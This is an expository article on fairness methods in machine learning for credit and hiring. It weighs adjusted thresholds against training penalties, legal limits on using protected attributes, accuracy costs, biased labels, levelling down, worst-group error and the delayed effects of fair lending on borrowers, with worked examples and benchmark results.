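*Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives some support to Cruz and Hardt in a different setting. It benchmarks models trained on synthetic data generated from real records under a formal privacy guarantee. Post-processing gave better trade-offs than methods that act before or during training, for both parity and equal opportunity. The advantage remained when the thresholds came from privacy-protected data instead of real records. Privacy protection distorts the data, which seems to harm methods that act earlier more than it harms post-processing.

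For a bank with tabular data and a good model, adjusted thresholds are therefore the baseline that a penalty has to outperform. They take little computation, work with any model that produces scores, and can be changed without retraining. The case for a penalty is stronger for images and text, for models too simple to give good scores, and when the bank cannot use group membership in its decisions.

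### Using the attribute at decision time

With a penalty, the bank usually doesn't need the attribute at decision time, which Han and colleagues give as one reason for studying methods that act during training. Separate thresholds do need it, and they treat people with the same score differently because of it. For legal reasons, this difference often determines which method is chosen.

Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no specific rule on cutoffs, but it forbids lenders to discriminate on these grounds in any part of a credit transaction, which is hard to reconcile with a lower threshold for one sex.

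Penalties are easier to defend legally than adjusted thresholds, because the same rule applies to everyone. But the developer still chose that rule with its effect on each group in mind, and neither statute says whether this is allowed. Lenders may also lack data on race or sex, because the regulation under the credit act generally bars them from asking, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending.

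In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment systems, use data covered by the prohibition when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. This permission suits a penalty or an audit better than adjusted thresholds, which require the data for every new applicant.

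Thresholds that differ by sex may also conflict with EU rules on equal treatment. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

In April 2025 a US executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended disparities, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the AI Act's permission beyond high-risk systems. Because both legal systems are changing, a developer should check the current rules before collecting the attribute for either method.

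## What the accuracy cost means and who bears it

Dependence penalties and adjusted thresholds both tend to lower measured accuracy. Some researchers argue that part of this loss is not real, because accuracy is measured against biased labels. Where the loss is real, average accuracy may not show which people receive worse decisions.

### Why fairness can lower the best possible accuracy

Suppose a bank could use the whole population of applicants to test every model it can train. Only some of those models are fair, so the most accurate fair model cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. If the most accurate model is fair, requiring fairness changes nothing. Otherwise, the bank has to use another model that is no more accurate and usually less accurate. A penalty has the same limit, since it can only move training away from the model with the lowest loss.

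Under parity, repayment rates alone set a minimum loss of accuracy. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its repayment rate, because approving more people than would repay includes some defaulters, and approving fewer leaves out some repayers. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the groups are equal in size, a common approval rate gives an average error of at least 20%, however good the features are. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites Menon and Williamson's related finding that maximum accuracy and fairness are compatible only if the label is independent of the sensitive attribute. Equalised odds has no such minimum, because a perfect model satisfies it, so the loss there comes from imperfect features.

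### Why accuracy sometimes rises

In practice, a model is trained on a sample and can fit differences between groups that are due to chance. Suppose 62% of group A and 58% of group B repay, and the bank estimates these rates from 25 past borrowers in each group. Separate estimates have an average squared error of 0.0096. A single pooled estimate for both groups has an error of 0.0052, even though it ignores a real difference. With 1,000 borrowers per group, the separate estimates are better, with an error of 0.00024 compared with 0.00052. Accuracy gains from treating groups alike should therefore disappear as the data set grows.

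Random errors in the labels strengthen the effect. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded difference between the groups shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, while the chance variation stays about the same.

A penalty can also improve accuracy when the population changes after training, as in Lowy and colleagues' test with coloured digits. The argument about the best possible accuracy doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the population stays the same.

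### Measuring accuracy against biased labels

In 2019 Michael Wick and colleagues argued that the trade-off is a false notion if the test labels are as biased as the training labels. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they started with fair data and added increasing amounts of label bias, which makes some labels wrong, and selection bias, which removes some people from the data. They then compared six models on biased and unbiased test data. On the unbiased data, fairer models had higher F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

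The simulation assumes that the true labels are fair, so it shows the effects of biased labels but not how common they are. Wick and colleagues also acknowledged that every fairness method they tested, except a semi-supervised one, failed under selection bias. To see why, suppose half of each group is qualified, but two-thirds of the qualified people in group B are missing from the data. A perfect model would approve 50% of the recorded people in group A and 25% in group B. A parity penalty would penalize this 25-point gap and push the model into making mistakes.

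*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, tested the argument on a school performance data set that has both biased and unbiased labels. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This result comes from a single data set, but if it holds elsewhere, rankings from ordinary benchmarks could be misleading when their labels are biased.

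### How a fairness condition can undo bias

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier from some kinds of biased data. They assume that the data on group A are accurate. Suppose group B has 600 job applicants, half of them qualified, and the best classifier is right about two-thirds of those it approves and two-thirds of those it rejects. Then two-thirds of the qualified people in group B go missing from the training data at random:

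| Group B | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| In reality, approved by the best classifier | 200 | 100 |
| In reality, rejected by the best classifier | 100 | 200 |
| In the data, approved by the best classifier | 67 | 100 |
| In the data, rejected by the best classifier | 33 | 200 |

In the recorded data, the unqualified now outnumber the qualified among the people the best classifier would approve, so ERM rejects everyone in group B. This is 75% accurate on the recorded data, compared with 67% for the best classifier, but in reality it is right only half the time.

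Under equal opportunity, a model can't reject everyone in group B unless it also rejects every qualified person in group A. If group A has 600 applicants with the same pattern, rejecting everyone in both groups makes 400 errors on the recorded data, while the best classifier makes 333. Using the plain gap in true positive rates as a penalty also selects the best classifier for any λ above 0.05.

The choice of fairness condition matters, because bias in the data can make the best classifier look unfair. These are its rates on the recorded data:

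| | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Group B, two-thirds of qualified people missing | 42% | 67% | 33% |
| Group B, two-thirds of qualified people labelled unqualified | 50% | 67% | 47% |

Parity fails when people are missing from the data, and equalised odds fails when labels are wrong. Equal opportunity holds in both cases, which is why Blum and Stangl recommend it even to organisations that care only about accuracy. But group A must be large enough to outweigh the misleading data on group B. In this example, that takes more than 200 group A applicants when people are missing and more than 1,000 when labels are wrong.

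The theorem also assumes that data is unlimited and that the best classifier approves the same share of both groups with the same error rate. Together, these conditions imply that the groups are equally qualified. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, but the most accurate classifier in the family must still be fair on the true data, and must also be robust.

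### Biased features

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), Dutta, Wei and colleagues assume that the labels are correct but the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. They use Chernoff information to measure how well the features separate qualified from unqualified people. This quantity approximates the lowest achievable error on a logarithmic scale. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 8.

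Suppose the curves are 3 apart in group A and 2 apart in group B, and half of each group is qualified. Chernoff information is 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, and the most accurate thresholds misclassify 6.7% of A and 15.9% of B. To identify the same share of qualified people in B as in A, the bank would have to lower B's threshold, which would raise B's false positive rate from 15.9% to 30.9% and its overall error to 18.8%.

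Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for which a fair classifier is also the most accurate. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data instead of the available biased data. But the theorem does not show that the ideal data describe real applicants. The bank has only the noisy scores, and its extra mistakes affect those applicants.

Their analysis of extra features is more useful to a bank. A second, independent measurement of group B, as informative as the first, would double the group's Chernoff information to 1.0 and cut its error to 7.9%. This would remove most of the trade-off without making anyone in group A worse off.

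### Why label bias needs evidence

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B have favourable labels. If the labels are correct, a classifier that satisfies parity must get at least 20% of cases wrong. If instead 80% of group B are qualified and half of them are mislabelled, a model that correctly identifies everyone who is qualified satisfies parity with no errors. Both cases produce the same records, so a developer who dismisses a loss of accuracy by citing biased labels needs outside evidence.

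Such evidence sometimes exists. Blum and Stangl point to randomised studies in which evaluators scored résumés from one group lower, and to crimes for which arrest rates differ much more between groups than offending rates do. They also concede that equal qualification rates may not be realistic in all settings. To gather such evidence, a company could ask new assessors to relabel a sample of applications without seeing which group each applicant belongs to. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject and see how many repay.

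### Small losses in public programmes

In some applications the measured loss of accuracy is too small for this dispute to matter. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. Reducing disparities between groups had a negligible effect on accuracy.

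A limited budget may partly explain this, since a programme loses little accuracy by choosing differently among people whose scores are close to the cutoff. The finding is good evidence for programmes of this kind, but it doesn't show that exact parity would have as small an effect on accuracy when the groups' needs differ widely.

### Who loses when a gap closes

A penalty on the difference between two groups' approval rates does not depend on how the difference closes. If the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the penalty falls to zero whether both rates become 60%, 50% or 40%. Which of these outcomes results depends on the prediction loss, which measures errors without regard to which group was worse off before.

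Penalising a difference in error rates can be worse still. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and no available model does better for B. The gap can close only if the model makes more mistakes on group A, for example by reversing a random 12.5% of its decisions. Researchers call this levelling down, because it harms the better-off group without helping the other. A milder version occurred in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, where the gap in true positive rates closed, almost entirely because the men's rate fell.

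### Gains and losses on tabular data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured how often one group's gain comes with another's loss. They tested eight methods on five tabular data sets with four types of model, which gave 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times per task and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

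Across the 256 combinations of method and single-attribute task, the privileged group's selection rate (the share of its members who received a favourable decision) fell in 133 cases (52%) and rose in 19. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose in 164 cases (64%) and fell in eight. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 14 of 32 tasks and its true positive rate in 17. It raised the unprivileged group's selection rate in 16 tasks and lowered it in four, half of the eight such cases across all methods. The unprivileged group's true positive rate also rose in 16 tasks and fell in four.

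These are the average rates over the 32 tasks:

| Method | Favourable decisions, privileged | Favourable decisions, unprivileged | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Adversary | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Reweighting the training data | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

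With the adversary, about four-fifths of the narrowing of the gap in favourable decision rates came from a lower rate for the privileged group. Post-processing lowered that group's rate by about as much but raised the unprivileged group's rate by much more. The adversary looks better on true positive rates, which fell by about 5 points for one group and rose by about 4 for the other.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, which is too strong a term because gains and losses did not match, and the privileged group's share showed no significant change in 104 cases. They also treat a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because it means more favourable decisions. That is reasonable for bail, but a loan to someone who cannot repay it may do harm.

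Earlier studies of images and text found levelling down instead, possibly because large networks overfit. By contrast, the models in the 2025 study had an average training error of 9%, and the effects on each group were similar in training and test data.

Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid losses by applying one method, MirrorFair, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with using MirrorFair for everybody, the privileged group received more favourable decisions in 19 of 32 tasks, and accuracy did not differ significantly in 28. The parity gap was larger in 16 tasks. This approach requires knowing each person's group at decision time. It also raised favourable decisions by 3.3 points overall, compared with 2.3 when MirrorFair was applied to everyone. A bank with a fixed number of loans could make those extra approvals only by turning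 down other applicants.

### Fairness without harm on images

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods under a rule that no group may do worse than it would under ordinary training. They used seven image data sets and more than 10,000 GPU hours. Much of the work went into tuning the ordinary models, since a poorly tuned baseline makes a fairness method look harmless. The choice of training algorithm, its learning rate and the pretrained weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness.

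The table shows how accuracy changed on test data. It counts data sets, and the columns refer to the group with higher accuracy under ordinary training and the group with lower accuracy:

| Method | Both groups gain | Higher group loses, lower gains | Both groups lose | Higher group gains, lower loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Madras and colleagues' adversary | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
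| Minimising the worst group's loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random changes to training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap penalty never benefited both groups, and in most cases it harmed both. The adversary's effect was again unpredictable. But these counts include small losses as well as large ones. Many people would accept the exchange on one set of celebrity photographs, where the gap penalty lowered the worse-off group's accuracy by only 0.6 points while the equalised-odds score rose from 82 to 94 out of 100.

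Tan and colleagues recommend trying random changes to the training images, a common way to reduce overfitting, before any specialised fairness method. This is sensible advice for improving accuracy, but the accuracy gap between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven data sets. Both groups gained accuracy, and the better-off group often gained more.

### When a loss is acceptable

Who loses depends on what the model distributes. If a bank has a fixed number of loans, approving more people in group B means approving fewer in group A. If group A's advantage came from biased labels, its loss only removes an unfair gain, and refusing every such loss would preserve the effects of the bias.

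Diagnosis is different, because a correct diagnosis for one patient does not leave fewer for others. Making more mistakes on one group therefore helps nobody, and Tan and colleagues argue that it violates the medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm. Most of the families may be disadvantaged, so worse predictions for one group cannot count as redistribution from rich to poor.

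People may also object to losses that do help another group. Chen and colleagues cite research in which even people with strongly egalitarian views resisted policies they saw as zero-sum. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) notes that parity between groups can require different treatment of similar individuals. A rejected applicant in group A may reasonably object if the bank approved someone in group B with the same chance of repaying. These objections are weaker if the bank has evidence that its estimates of applicants' chances of repaying are biased against group B.

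### Minimising the worst group's error

Diana and colleagues replace equality with a different goal, which is to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. In the example with error rates of 10% and 20%, this leaves group A at 10%, since raising its error would not help group B. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train the model with the lowest weighted error.
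3. Multiply each group's weight by a number that grows with its error, so that the next model pays more attention to the groups with the most mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then choose at random among all the trained models for each decision.

If each training run finds the best possible model, the highest group error rate comes within a tolerance ε of its minimum after ln K / (2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. With four groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. The method doesn't need group membership at decision time, and the groups can overlap, so it can protect women, older people and older women at once.

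The worst-group solution minimises the highest group error, so no group does worse under it than under the best solution with equal errors. If every group has an error of 38% in the equal solution, the highest error in the worst-group solution is at most 38%. On COMPAS, group errors in the worst-group solution ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%, and equalising them raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%. These figures come from the training data, so they measure how well the algorithm minimises its objective but not how large the errors would be for new defendants.

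In the benchmark of image models, a method that minimised the worst group's loss during training lowered the worst group's test accuracy on five of the seven data sets. A worst-group objective also leaves any remaining gap between groups in place, and it relies on the recorded labels being correct. If the labels understate how many people in group B are qualified, the model can have a low measured error on group B while rejecting most of the group's qualified members.

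A developer may want to limit only harmful errors, such as wrongly predicting that a defendant will reoffend. Minimising the highest false positive rate of any group is pointless on its own, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero. Diana and colleagues therefore cap the rate for every group and minimise the overall error. On COMPAS, a cap of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, compared with 44% for a cap of zero.

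### When equal approval rates harm borrowers

A favourable decision can harm the person who receives it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues modelled how loans change borrowers' credit scores, assuming that repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 80% to break even. A fairness requirement can help borrowers between these two levels by extending them loans that would raise their scores on average but lose the bank money.

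It can also go too far. Suppose 75% of group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 30% chance. In group B, 20% have a 95% chance, 30% have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance. The bank maximises its profit under each requirement:

| Bank's loss on a default | Group B's share of applicants | Requirement | Approved in group B | Average score change in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
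| 4 or 10 times the profit | Any | None | 20% | +12.8 |
| 4 times the profit | 30% | Equal approval rates | 50% | +15.0 |
| 4 times the profit | 18% | Equal approval rates | 75% | −5.6 |
| 4 times the profit | 18% | Equal true positive rates | 50% | +15.0 |
| 10 times the profit | 18% | Equal approval rates | 20% | +12.8 |

In the third row, the bank keeps approving 75% of group A because the group is large and profitable. To approve group B at the same rate, it lends to many people in group B who will probably default. When group B makes up 30% of applicants, those bad loans would cost the bank too much, so it lowers the approval rate for both groups to 50%, and group B benefits. In the last row, defaults are so expensive that the bank cuts group A's approvals from 75% to 20%. Group B neither gains nor loses, so this is levelling down.

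Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, in a population they set at 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of black borrowers, but requiring equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither requirement lowered it. A penalty produces a policy between the unconstrained one and the equal one, so a developer who raises λ too far can overshoot the most helpful approval rate.

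Liu and colleagues found settings in which requiring equal true positive rates causes harm and requiring equal approval rates helps. If the bank underestimates group B's ability to repay, both requirements are more likely to help. In the third row of the table, if the applicants rated at 30% really had a 70% chance of repaying, the average score would rise by almost 17 points instead of falling.

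The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a rejection has no effect on an applicant's score. Under its assumptions, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, because a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's score on average. That may not hold for a lender that profits from late fees or seized collateral.

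Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender who wants to help a disadvantaged group could directly maximise that group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. This requires a good prediction of how loans affect borrowers, but not a comparison with group A. In the example where a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, the best policy would approve 50% of group B and continue to approve 75% of group A. It would reduce the bank's profit on group B to zero, so a bank with a tighter limit would have to approve fewer group B applicants.
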